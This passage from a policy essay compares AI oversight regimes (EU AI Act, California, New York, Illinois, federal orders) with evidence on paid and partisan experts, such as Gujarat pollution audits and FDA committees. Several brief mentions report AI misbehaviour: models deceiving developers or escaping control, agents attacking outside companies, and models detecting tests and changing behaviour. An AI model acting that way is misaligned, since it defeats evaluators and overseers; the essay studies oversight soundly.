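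The code also calls for signatories to use qualified, independent outside evaluators, with two exceptions. A company may do without them if its model is similar to, or safer than, one that has already passed the code's assessment, or if it searched early for qualified evaluators, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and failed to appoint any. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This exception is realistic because the profession is young, but it also means that a shortage of evaluators weakens the check on every company at once.

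The Act gives outside scientists a formal route for disputing a company's estimate. A scientific panel, whose experts must be independent of AI companies, can send the Commission a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk across the EU, or that a model meets the conditions for systemic risk and should be on the Commission's list. The panel must give its reasons, and it asks the Commission to request any information it needs from a company.

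An alert does not oblige the Commission to act, so the panel is advisory, though it has unusually good access to the Commission. Its members can raise a concern without waiting for officials to ask, which the EPA's early reviewers could not count on. But they depend on the Commission for evidence and for action.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has also been able to act on its own doubts. Its AI Office can evaluate a model to check compliance when the company's documents are not enough, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert. It can demand access to the model, including its source code, and can appoint outside experts, such as members of the panel, to test it. The Commission can then require the company to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A company that refuses access can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15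 million, whichever is higher.

These powers come close to Milgrom's remedy, because the Commission can demand proof of what a company claims. But outsiders may find it hard to tell how officials use them. The Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, subject to protection for trade secrets, but it doesn't require alerts or evaluations to be published. The panel could therefore send an alert, or the AI Office could test a model, without the public knowing.

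### Disclosure in California and New York

California's SB 53, passed in 2025, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

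The definition also addresses a common argument between companies and their critics. It excludes risks from information that anyone could find in similar form elsewhere, as long as the other source isn't an AI model of the same general kind. A company can therefore cite a textbook to show that a risk doesn't count, but not a competitor's model that would have given the same answer.

After that, SB 53 leaves the technical judgements to the company. A large frontier developer must publish a framework describing how it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, how it tests for them and how it uses third parties. It must follow the framework and review it every year. When it releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results, and disclose how much outside evaluators were involved. A company that used no outside evaluators could apparently comply by saying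 so.

An earlier draft of SB 53 would have required annual third-party audits from 2030, a date that gave the small auditing industry time to grow, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's analysis, *SB 53*. The enacted law does not require them.

Under SB 53, no state agency may replace a company's estimate with its own. The state can penalise a company for making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, unless the company made the statement in good faith and had reasonable grounds for it, so an honest and reasonable estimate is lawful even if it turns out to be badly wrong. Unlike the adviser in Crawford and Sobel's model, a company can be penalised for lying, which should make published estimates more informative. But the law gives the state no power to test an AI model, so the state would probably need a whistleblower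 or an accident to discover a lie.

Some estimates are not made public. Companies must send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of the risks from internal use of their models, where a dangerous ability may first appear. These summaries are due every three months or on another reasonable schedule the companies choose. They are exempt from the state's public records law, as are reports of critical safety incidents. Starting in 2027, the public will get an annual summary of incidents without company names.

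Incidents are one of the few ways to check whether an estimate was right, but SB 53 defines them narrowly. Loss of control of a model counts if it causes death or bodily injury. Deceiving the developer counts if it happens outside a test designed to provoke deception and materially increases catastrophic risk. Yet an attack that injures nobody can still be strong evidence that a company underestimated its model. In September 2026, after AI agents had attacked outside companies, Governor Gavin Newsom asked officials how to extend reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents", according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

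New York's RAISE Act closely follows California's law. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026 and that it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The act covers the same models as California's, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. An earlier version required third-party audits, but lawmakers removed that requirement.

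The biggest difference between New York's law and California's is that New York's creates an office with the power to make rules. The office sits within the state's Department of Financial Services, and large developers pay for it. According to the law firm Davis Polk, it will also enforce parts of the Act, and the state attorney general will enforce others. California's law gives its Office of Emergency Services a much narrower rulemaking power, for recognising equivalent federal reporting standards. The New York office can therefore add detail to the law without waiting for the legislature. If its officials build up technical expertise, their authority on technical questions could grow well beyond what the statute gives them now.

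### Audits and licensed verifiers

Illinois requires independent third-party audits, which California and New York dropped. Under SB 315, which became law in July 2026, large frontier developers must be audited every year from 2028. The auditors must be qualified professionals, and Kalkar and colleagues describe the audits as covering catastrophic risk assessments. The company still produces the estimate, but the auditor must examine it.

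Other states have taken up a more ambitious idea, "regulatory markets", proposed by Gillian Hadfield, a professor who studies law and AI. Governments would decide what safety outcomes they want and license private regulators to pursue them, and AI developers would have to buy oversight from one of these regulators. Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, developed a version he calls private governance, and the non-profit Fathom turned it into a model law. Supporters think private verifiers can understand the technology better than legislators do and update their standards faster, according to AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*.

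The same essay reports that California's SB 813, which Fathom backed, failed, but this is true only of the version it describes. Newsom approved a rewritten bill on 9 September 2026, as the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) shows.

The rewriting took away most of the private verifier's legal power. A March 2025 version gave developers civil immunity for harm caused by a model that a private body had certified, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). Another draft, in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), replaced immunity with a presumption that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, which an injured person could try to disprove. Under the enacted law, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," a lawsuit over harm.

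Under the March 2025 version, a private body's judgement could have ended a case before a court looked at the model. Now a court can weigh an audit alongside other evidence and disagree with it. Lawmakers gave verifiers very little influence over judges by statute and left them to earn the rest.

SB 813 also lets the company decide whether to hire a verifier. It does not require anyone who develops or uses AI to undergo an audit. The office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, calls the framework voluntary in *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*.

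California's Government Operations Agency will decide which auditors qualify as independent verification organisations (IVOs). Applicants must show their expertise and describe the benchmarks, metrics and methods they plan to use, so IVOs largely propose how to measure risk and the state decides whether to accept their proposals. The agency must also hold working groups on standards that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Companies therefore get a say in the standards that IVOs will later apply to them, although their engineers may quickly notice a standard that favours a competitor.

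A verifier may take payment from the company it assesses, at reasonable market rates, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. This blocks the crudest form of bias, but the company can still hire a different verifier next time, a concern evaluators raised with Bauer-Kahan. The agency must write procedures for suspending or removing verifiers that account for conflicts of interest and misleading audit reports.

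Each IVO must report every year to the agency and the legislature on its methods, governance and funding. The law doesn't require this report to include what the IVO found about any model, so the public may not learn whether a particular model passed.

The companion law, AB 1405, covers a wider group of auditors. From 2029, only registered auditors may audit the controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. A voluntary test of how well a model can hack may fall outside this definition, because no state law requires it. An auditor gives its report to the company. The state can investigate misconduct and remove the auditor from the register.

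The legislature weakened AB 1405's limits on auditors taking jobs with the companies they audit. An earlier version banned auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The final law stops them from seeking or accepting such a job only while they take part in the audit. The law is stricter about people who move from a company to an audit firm. The firm may not assign them to an audit of that company if they held material responsibility there for the subject of the audit during the previous 12 months, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. If capture works through the hope of a future job, as Stigler's followers might suspect, the 12-month ban that the legislature removed was the more useful restriction.

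Newsom soon decided the timetable was too slow. On 18 September 2026 he ordered the agency to publish the criteria for IVOs by 1 May 2027, about eight months before the statutory deadline, and to open the register of auditors that year.

In May 2026, Connecticut's legislature passed a pilot programme that lets the state select up to five independent verification organisations (IVOs) to assess AI systems against the state's own risk standards. According to AI Frontiers, certification would help a company in court but not fully protect it. Virginia has asked a commission to study whether IVOs would be useful, and an Ohio bill would create a voluntary licence for them.

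The FRONTIER Act, introduced in Congress in July 2026, would make these assessments compulsory nationwide. Large developers would have to hire IVOs licensed through the Commerce Department. The IVOs would check every six months that the companies were reducing catastrophic risks and would report to federal overseers. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, called for a committee vote in September, but the bill had not received one by October, Jefferson Public Radio reported.

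### The federal threshold and the White House accord

President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gives the director of the National Security Agency control of a classified cyber threshold. The government makes the estimate, but companies take part voluntarily. A model that reaches the threshold becomes a "covered frontier model", and the director must consult other officials before making that determination. The Commerce Department, which houses the government's AI testing centre, helps design the testing process but is not among the bodies the order names for consultation on the determination.

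A developer can ask the government whether a model qualifies, and officials share their assessments with developers "as appropriate". The order gives developers no right to challenge the answer. But it bars using these provisions to create a compulsory licence or approval process for new models, so a developer that disagrees can decline to take part.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that Executive Order 14409 does not itself define a covered frontier model, and warns that models may escape review if major developers do not participate or if officials set narrow criteria. It also invites Congress to compare this voluntary approach with the government's order that Anthropic suspend access to a model. That comparison makes the executive order look less voluntary, because a company that expects the government to use export controls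 against it may decide it is safer to cooperate, even though the executive order does not compel it to.

The White House accord of September 2026 requires even less of the government. The president and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it, and the companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. The Associated Press described it as self-policing. The accord has no legal force, so it gives nobody the power to make a company act on an auditor's conclusion that a model is too dangerous.

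California officials responded in November with proposals that would move much of this authority to the state. Four experts, including Hadfield, advised on them. The state would set baseline safety standards and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). It could also limit the use of AI to build more advanced AI and order a company to shut down a dangerous model in an emergency.

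The panel also recommended that the state consider assigning evaluators to companies, which now choose their own, as CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports. Assignment could do more for an evaluator's independence than SB 813's payment rule, because an evaluator who displeased a company would not have to fear losing the next contract to a more agreeable rival. Under the recommendations, companies would also have to report critical safety incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days. The legislature would have to pass new laws to carry out most of the recommendations, and its members can introduce bills from 7 December.

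## Experiments on paid and partisan experts

The recommendation that California assign evaluators to AI companies has a precedent in Gujarat, India. In 2009 and 2010, economists and the state's pollution regulator assigned auditors to about half of the factories in an audit scheme, while the rest kept choosing their own (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013, *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*).

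Four other studies help explain how money and loyalty affect experts and the people who rely on them. The subjects were forensic psychologists, doctors and members of the public, so the findings apply to AI evaluators only to the extent that their work and audience are similar to those in the studies.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, Gujarat's High Court has required heavily polluting factories to submit an annual environmental audit. Under the old arrangement, each factory chose and paid its own auditor. The auditor was supposed to visit three times a year, sample the factory's wastewater and chimney gases, and report to both the factory and the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. On paper, the scheme had safeguards, such as barring auditors from serving the same factory for more than three years in a row and allowing the board to strike off anyone who filed a false report.

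Regulators, auditors and factories all agreed that the reports were unreliable. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of factory, cost about 40,000 to carry out. Many auditors probably didn't take all the samples. The regulatory board thought the readings were useless and barely looked at them.

The researchers randomly assigned about half of the 473 eligible factories in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat to new rules. They picked the auditor for each of these factories at random and paid a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the readings. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate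 half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the engineers also repeated readings at factories under the old rules, without warning the auditors. Auditors had reported that 93 per cent of these factories were within the legal limit for airborne dust, with 73 per cent in a narrow band just below it. The engineers found 59 per cent over the limit and only 19 per cent in that band. If the factories had been cleaning up just enough to comply, the engineers would also have found them clustered below the limit.

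Across all pollutants, the engineers found 56 per cent of readings at these factories within the limit, and the auditors' figure was 29 percentage points higher. The new rules cut this gap by 23 points, or about 80 per cent. Some false reporting remained, with auditors still reporting too many dust readings just below the limit.

Several audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit when the researchers had assigned it to a factory than when the factory had hired it. Better auditors joining the new scheme therefore can't explain the improvement.

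About six months after the last audits, factories under the new rules were also polluting less than those under the old rules, by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the readings vary). The improvement was mostly in water pollution and came from the dirtiest factories, so the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. The size of the reduction depends partly on a few extremely high readings at factories under the old rules. It fell to 0.11 standard deviations when the researchers capped the top 1 per cent of readings, although they believe the extreme readings were genuine.

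Honest reports were riskiest for the dirtiest factories. The board threatened closure or cut off a factory's electricity over 70 per cent of the time when its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, but less than 10 per cent of the time when they found it below one and a half times the limit. This suggests that if an AI law requires audits but gives no official the power to act on them, making the audits more honest might change very little.

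### Why the package can't be taken apart

Every factory in the new scheme got the same package of changes, so comparing the old and new schemes shows only the combined effect. The researchers had too few factories to test each change separately, and they expected some to fail on their own. If nobody checked the readings, an auditor could take a higher fee without doing better work. If factories still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would bring in business, even with some checks. Random assignment would do little if the fee didn't cover the cost of taking samples.

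There is some evidence about paying for accuracy. Reported pollution under the new rules jumped by 0.26 standard deviations when bonuses for accuracy began. But the bonuses began for everyone in the new scheme at once, so something else that changed that year could have caused the jump.

The experiment is therefore good evidence for combining a central fund with random assignment and checks, but it doesn't show whether a central fund alone would improve AI evaluation. It gives even less support to California's SB 813, which bars payment that depends on the result but lets the company choose its verifier. Gujarat's auditors had faced penalties for false reports since 1996, but many still filed them.

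### Checking an AI evaluator's readings

The engineers could check a pollution reading by putting a second instrument in the same pipe. A second laboratory could similarly check some AI results, such as UK AISI's count of Mythos Preview's successful attacks on a simulated network.

Even then, it would need many attempts. If the model's true success rate is 30 per cent, the rate UK AISI saw in its ten attempts, an honest laboratory running ten more would see one to five successes about 92 per cent of the time. A regulator that cut an evaluator's pay for reporting one success when the checker saw five would often punish bad luck. The Gujarat researchers reduced this problem by averaging each auditor's errors over nine pollutants.

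Nobody can use a second instrument to check the conclusion that a model could defeat a well-defended company, or that it has a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. A second evaluator can give another opinion, but the two may agree only because they share an assumption. Repeating the test would discourage evaluators from inventing results, but they could still slant their conclusions.

The measurement can also mislead. Gujarat's auditors arranged their visits in advance, so a factory could run its cleaning equipment for the day. The engineers avoided this by arriving unannounced. An AI evaluator can disguise a test, but as Rost warned, recent models can sometimes detect one and change their behaviour. If that happens, the original evaluator and the checker could get the same wrong answer.

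Random assignment would also be harder in AI. Gujarat had 42 audit firms doing similar work in the first year, whereas AI evaluators are few and specialised, and an expert in biological weapons can't easily replace an expert in hacking. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in fields where an auditor needs time to learn about a client. Longer assignments would help evaluators understand complicated AI systems, but would also give them more time to grow loyal to the companies.

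### Experts who think they have a side

Many of Gujarat's auditors must have known they were reporting false numbers. Experts can also lean towards a client without realising it. Court cases can't show how often this happens because lawyers look for experts who are likely to support them, as the Association for Psychological Science explains in *Predicting Sexual Crime*. When an evaluator hired by an AI company reports a low risk, it is similarly unclear whether the company influenced the evaluator or picked one who already thought the risk was low.

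Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues avoided this problem in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013) by assigning the experts to sides themselves. They paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to assess offenders, and led some to believe they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence. According to Big Think, all of them scored the same four files from old criminal cases.

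The experts used two standard tools for assessing risk. The Static-99R relies mainly on facts such as an offender's age and previous convictions, while the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised requires more judgement, for instance about whether the offender feels remorse. Experts who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores than those who thought they were working for the defence. The gap was as large as 0.85 standard deviations, and it was generally wider on the psychopathy checklist. If the scores follow a bell curve, a gap that large means a randomly chosen prosecution expert would give a higher score than a randomly chosen defence expert about 73 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if there were no bias.

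The researchers later sent the experts their scores so they could compare themselves with the others, but Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court* reports that they still didn't recognise their own bias. An AI evaluator's sincere assurance that a client has no influence is therefore weak evidence. Paying evaluators from a central fund might not solve the problem either, because an evaluator can feel loyal to a company without depending on it for money.

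The difference between the two tools suggests that evaluators could partly address the problem by writing down their scoring rules before they see any results, which would leave them less room to favour a client. Such rules are easy to write for counting the steps in a simulated attack, but much harder to write for deciding whether a model deceived its user deliberately or what a test result implies about the real world.

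It is hard to guess from this experiment how large the bias would be among AI evaluators, for two reasons. Each expert in a trial knows there is an opposing side, while an AI evaluator may see itself as helping a company find problems. Also, every expert in the experiment had a side, so the experiment measured the gap between the two groups but not how far either was from a neutral judgement.

Researchers could adapt this experiment to AI fairly cheaply. They could give many evaluators the same records of a model's behaviour and tell some that the developer had hired them and others that a regulator had. Comparing both groups with a third, for which no client was named, would show in which direction each client shifted the evaluators' judgments.

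### Readers who know who paid

If experts lean towards the people who pay them, readers have a reason to be sceptical. *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures* (Kesselheim, Robertson and colleagues, 2012) tested how funding disclosures affect doctors' trust in research. The researchers sent summaries of trials of three invented drugs to 503 American specialists in internal medicine, and 269 replied. They randomly varied the quality of each trial, through features such as its size and whether patients knew which treatment they were getting. They also varied the funding statement, which named a drug company or the National Institutes of Health (a government agency), or was missing.

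The doctors recognised good methods and gave them a lot of weight. The odds that a doctor would be more willing to prescribe the drug were about three times as high for a high-quality trial as for a medium-quality one. Naming a drug company as the funder lowered the odds to 0.68 times what they were with no funding statement. If we multiply the two effects, a high-quality trial with company funding still has about twice the odds of a medium-quality trial with no stated funder. Doctors trusted government-funded trials the most.

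The doctors marked down company-funded trials by a similar amount whether the methods were good or bad. According to the Petrie-Flom Center (2012), a health law centre at Harvard, this worried the researchers, who thought the "methodologic rigor of a trial, not its funding disclosure," should mainly determine its credibility.

I think the doctors have a better case than this suggests. A summary of a trial's methods, even good ones, doesn't show whether the company withheld other trials or whether someone altered the data. The false audits in Gujarat came from certified auditors using a standard format, so a reader who judged them by their stated methods would have believed them. The experiment can't show how large the discount should be, because its trials were invented and had no true result to compare with.

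*Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (NEJM, 2012) notes that the participants also knew the study was about funding. Some may have exaggerated their scepticism to avoid looking naive. The summaries described drugs that looked useful, so the study doesn't show whether doctors would also discount a company-funded trial that found the company's own drug dangerous. Crawford and Sobel's model suggests they should trust that result more.

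The experiment suggests that company funding makes a private AI evaluator less credible, and that careful work only partly makes up for this. The loss of credibility could be larger than it was among doctors, who have learned what a good drug trial looks like. AI evaluation has no equally familiar checklist, so an official who can't judge the methods may rely more on who paid.

### Experts who share our values

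Removing company funding won't make everyone trust the same evaluator. In *Cultural Cognition of Scientific Consensus* (2011), Dan Kahan, Hank Jenkins-Smith and Donald Braman asked about 1,500 American adults whether a fictional scientist was a "trustworthy and knowledgeable expert". The scientist always had excellent credentials, including membership of the National Academy of Sciences. They randomly varied whether he described the risk as high or low on three topics, which were climate change, nuclear waste and laws that let people carry concealed handguns.

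Participants had also answered questions about their values. When the scientist said climate change was dangerous, 88 per cent of people with egalitarian and communitarian values accepted him as an expert, compared with 23 per cent of people who favoured hierarchy and individualism. When he said the risk was low, the second group was more likely to accept him. His credentials were identical in both versions, so people were judging his expertise partly by his conclusion.

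People may still accept what most experts believe. Kahan's theory also predicts that telling the public about a scientific consensus will drive opposing groups further apart, but van der Linden (2017), a psychologist with a rival theory, replied in *Gateway Illusion or Cultural Cognition Confusion?* that this prediction has largely failed. He could be right even if people dismiss individual scientists as false experts, since it is harder to dismiss most of a profession.

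The result applies to AI only if opinions about its risks follow people's wider values, as opinions about climate change do in the United States. It also concerns the public. Officials with technical staff can examine an evaluator's tests, although the politicians they answer to may react much as the participants did. If AI risk becomes a partisan issue, a single evaluator, however independent, could lose half its audience by publishing an unwelcome result.

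### The cost of admitting uncertainty

Evaluators may also worry that admitting uncertainty will lose them trust. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) tested whether it does in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, using four online experiments and one on the BBC News website, with 5,780 participants in total.

In the first experiment, 1,122 people read a figure for British unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. Some saw only the figure. Others also saw a numerical range, such as 1,413,000 to 1,555,000 unemployed people, or a statement that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". On a seven-point scale, average trust in the figure was 4.52 when it appeared alone, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the statement. The small drop for the range could have been due to chance.

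In the pooled data from the four online experiments, a numerical range reduced trust in the figure by 0.15 standard deviations, and an explicit verbal warning reduced it by 0.55. The range had almost no effect on trust in the people who produced the figure, while the warning reduced it by 0.21. On the BBC website, 1,531 readers answered questions about a news article on unemployment. Those who saw a range of 3.7 to 4.1 per cent noticed the uncertainty, but the range didn't significantly reduce their trust in the figure or in the statisticians.

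One experiment used immigration figures, which are more politically divisive. People who opposed immigration trusted the figures less overall, but stating the uncertainty affected them no differently from anyone else. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2021) reports a larger international test, with 10,519 people, during the COVID-19 pandemic. Again, giving a range slightly reduced trust in the number but not in its source.

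AI evaluators should therefore give a range where they can calculate one, as UK AISI could for its estimate of how fast models' cyber abilities are growing. OpenAI's statement that it "cannot rule out" a Critical level of capability is closer to the verbal warnings that reduced trust more, but a range may not have been available. There is no method for calculating how far a simulated network differs from a real company, as there is for the likely error in an unemployment survey.

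The results may be reassuring partly because readers paid little attention to the size of the uncertainty. In the second experiment, the researchers halved or doubled the width of the unemployment range, and participants rated the figure as about equally uncertain. An official might likewise treat a very rough AI risk estimate as fairly precise.

The experiments also didn't test what happens when an opponent argues that the uncertainty makes the figure worthless. Participants just read a short text and gave their opinion. AI evaluators may face determined critics, as the EPA did. A closer test for AI would show people an evaluator's estimate, followed by a company's criticism of it, and measure whether they trusted the evaluator less when the estimate came with a range than when it was a single number.

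## Statistical studies of advisers, auditors and AI evaluators

Researchers have used the records of the FDA, the American drug regulator, to follow expert advice through to a regulator's decision, which the experiments with auditors, psychologists and doctors didn't do. The agency can ask a committee of outside experts whether to approve a drug or restrict one already on sale. The committee usually votes, nearly always in public, so anyone can compare its advice with the decision of the FDA, which is free to ignore the vote.

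Such comparisons are weaker evidence than experiments. The FDA chooses which drugs go to a committee, drug companies choose which experts to pay, and AI developers choose which evaluators get access. Any of these choices can produce a pattern that looks like influence or bias.

### How often the FDA follows its committees

*Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (Zhang, Schwartz and Ross, 2019) compared committee votes with FDA decisions for 376 meetings between 2008 and 2015. The FDA went against its committee 22 per cent of the time. *When FDA and Advisory Committees Disagree* (Brennan, 2019) reports that the agency was stricter than the committee in 62 cases and more lenient in 21.

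The details suggest that the FDA was mainly slower to act than its advisers, although these totals make it look more cautious. In 12 of the 27 meetings on the safety of products already on sale, the committee wanted a new warning or another restriction that the FDA hadn't introduced a year later. Counting these cases and the approvals it withheld, the agency had failed to take a step its committee favoured in 73 of the 83 disagreements. Carpenter's theory of reputation explains the hesitation over new drugs better than it explains the missing warnings.

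Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, studied drug committee votes from 2010 to 2021. The FDA's actions matched 262 of 298 votes (88 per cent), and when the two disagreed, the FDA was usually more lenient. This seems to contradict the earlier study by Zhang and colleagues, possibly because that study looked only one year ahead, while Daval and colleagues also followed the votes until 30 November 2022. Their figures for new drugs differ considerably depending on which date is used.

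| Disagreement over a new drug | One year after the vote | By 30 November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Committee in favour, FDA had not approved | 22 of 149 votes | 5 of 147 votes |
| Committee against, FDA had approved | 8 of 66 votes | 20 of 60 votes |

(The last column leaves out eight votes that a later committee vote replaced.) After one year, the FDA was the stricter party in 73 per cent of the disagreements, but by late 2022 it was the more lenient one in 80 per cent.

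Neither date is clearly right. Counting every approval after a negative vote as an overruling exaggerates the conflict, because the FDA took a median of 700 days to approve these drugs and new evidence may have appeared by then. Stopping after a year treats delays as refusals. Of the 48 new products that the FDA held back in the study by Zhang and colleagues, 29 later won approval.

### Why agreement doesn't prove influence

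A match of almost 90 per cent sounds like strong influence, but some agreement would occur by chance. Committees favoured 69 per cent of the new drugs in Daval and colleagues' study, and the FDA had approved 63 per cent within a year. Two bodies that approved drugs at these rates, but paid no attention to each other or to the evidence, would agree about 55 per cent of the time:

0.69 × 0.63 + 0.31 × 0.37 ≈ 0.55

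The actual figure was 86 per cent. The committee and the agency's staff consider much of the same evidence, which could explain a large part of the difference.

Daval and colleagues suggest that advisers may persuade the FDA, or may predict what it was already going to do. The agency might also organise a meeting to favour the decision it wants, and it has the means to do so. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, explains in *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026) that FDA staff choose the topic of a drug meeting and decide what expertise it needs. The FDA can also appoint temporary members for a single meeting.

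Temporary members made up half of the voters at the 88 meetings covered by *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021* (Chaudhry, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). The temporary members' majority view matched the FDA's decision 87.5 per cent of the time, compared with 80.7 per cent for permanent members, but the difference could be due to chance. A larger difference might suggest that the FDA chose temporary members who agreed with it, but wouldn't prove it, because temporary members may also know more about the drug in question.

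The wording of the question affects what a vote means. A committee considering the cancer drug selinexor voted that approval should wait for the results of a clinical trial, but the FDA approved the drug before those results arrived. An adviser who wants more data may vote the same way as one who thinks a drug doesn't work, so a count of votes doesn't distinguish them. Audrey Zhang told Brennan that her study would miss hesitation that members expressed in discussion.

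The FDA also decides whether to ask for advice. It held 50 drug committee meetings in 2012 and 18 in 2021, while the rate of agreement stayed fairly steady. An agency can keep its rate of agreement high by not asking when it expects an unwelcome answer. For example, after one committee declined to endorse a third dose of the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID-19 vaccine for the general population, the FDA authorised it a few months later without consulting the committee again.

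*Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, a review of research on the agency, says the FDA is reluctant to go back to its advisers before controversial reversals because it wants to protect its reputation. The counts can't establish that motive. Daval and colleagues mention more innocent reasons for the overall decline in meetings, including the cost of preparing them and disruption from the pandemic.

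Advisory committees may still influence decisions through public pressure. When the FDA approved aducanumab, a treatment for Alzheimer's disease, after a committee voted almost unanimously against it, the controversy drew attention to how the agency uses its advisers. If officials want to avoid another such controversy, a public vote can constrain them even when it doesn't persuade them. An AI evaluator who reports privately to a company has no similar way to put pressure on it to follow the advice.

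### Advisers with ties to drug companies

Zhang and colleagues found no association between conflicts of interest on a committee and how likely the FDA was to disagree with it. This doesn't settle whether money affects the advice itself, which Pham-Kanter (2014) examined in *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees*, using 15,739 votes by 1,379 committee members between 1997 and 2011.

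Members with a financial interest only in the company seeking approval had 1.49 times the odds of voting in its favour as members with no ties. For members with interests in both that company and its competitors, the odds ratio was 1.16, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The ratio was 4.97 for members who served on an advisory board for that company alone.

Odds ratios can make an effect look larger than it is. Suppose members without ties support the company 60 per cent of the time, or odds of 1.5 to 1. An odds ratio of 1.49 would mean that members with ties support it 69 per cent of the time, and a ratio of 4.97 would mean 88 per cent.

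Two earlier studies found no statistically significant relationship between FDA advisers' financial ties and their votes, according to The Milbank Quarterly's *How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees?* Pham-Kanter had far more data, so she could detect smaller effects. She concludes that ties to one company are associated with biased votes, but ties to several are not.

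The second part of that conclusion is weaker than it looks, because the estimates for both groups are uncertain. A rough comparison based on their p-values suggests that if the two groups were really the same, chance would produce a gap this large more than a third of the time. The study therefore gives little reason to treat ties to several companies as safe.

Even the first part doesn't show that money changes votes. A company might invite doctors onto its advisory board because they already think well of its drug, and those doctors might have voted for it without being paid. The FDA also excludes some members with conflicts and lets others take part because it needs their expertise. Both the companies and the agency had therefore selected the people whose votes the study counts.

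Such studies may also miss some ties. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026), in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, counted a tie if a member representing patients or consumers led or was regularly active in an advocacy group that received drug company money in the same year. At least one representative had such a tie at 38 per cent of 234 voting meetings between 2013 and 2022. At 11 per cent of meetings, the money came from the company whose drug was under review. They didn't test whether these representatives voted differently. But if members with hidden ties also lean towards companies, studies that count them as having no ties will underestimate the effect of money.

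An AI evaluator with several developers as clients resembles an FDA adviser with ties to several drug makers. Those clients may have competing interests in whether one company's model is judged safe to release, but they are more likely to want the same answer on whether a whole type of risk needs regulation.

### When bond issuers began to pay

Credit rating agencies also have many clients, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) gave higher ratings once the companies it rated were paying for them. S&P estimates how likely borrowers are to repay their debts. It charged investors for its ratings of company bonds until July 1974, when it began charging the companies that issued the bonds. Its rival Moody's had made the same change four years earlier. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) used this difference in timing to study the effect of who pays.

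They compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds from 1971 to 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P changed its fees, its ratings rose until the gap disappeared. The average increase was about a fifth of a rating category, which Jiang and colleagues estimate was worth $51,000 a year in lower interest payments. The calculation subtracts one gap from another:

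effect = (S&P − Moody's, after the change) − (S&P − Moody's, before it)

An improving economy should raise both agencies' ratings, so comparing the agencies removes its effect. The comparison would not remove the effect of a change at S&P alone, such as new managers or methods. That kind of explanation is less likely, though, because S&P raised its ratings only for bonds that would probably bring in higher fees or whose issuers had weaker credit, and new methods would probably have affected other bonds too.

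The audit experiment in Gujarat couldn't isolate the effect of payment, whereas the known change at S&P was who paid. But the S&P comparison doesn't show which ratings were more accurate, because S&P might have been too harsh when investors paid. Researchers would need to check later defaults to find out.

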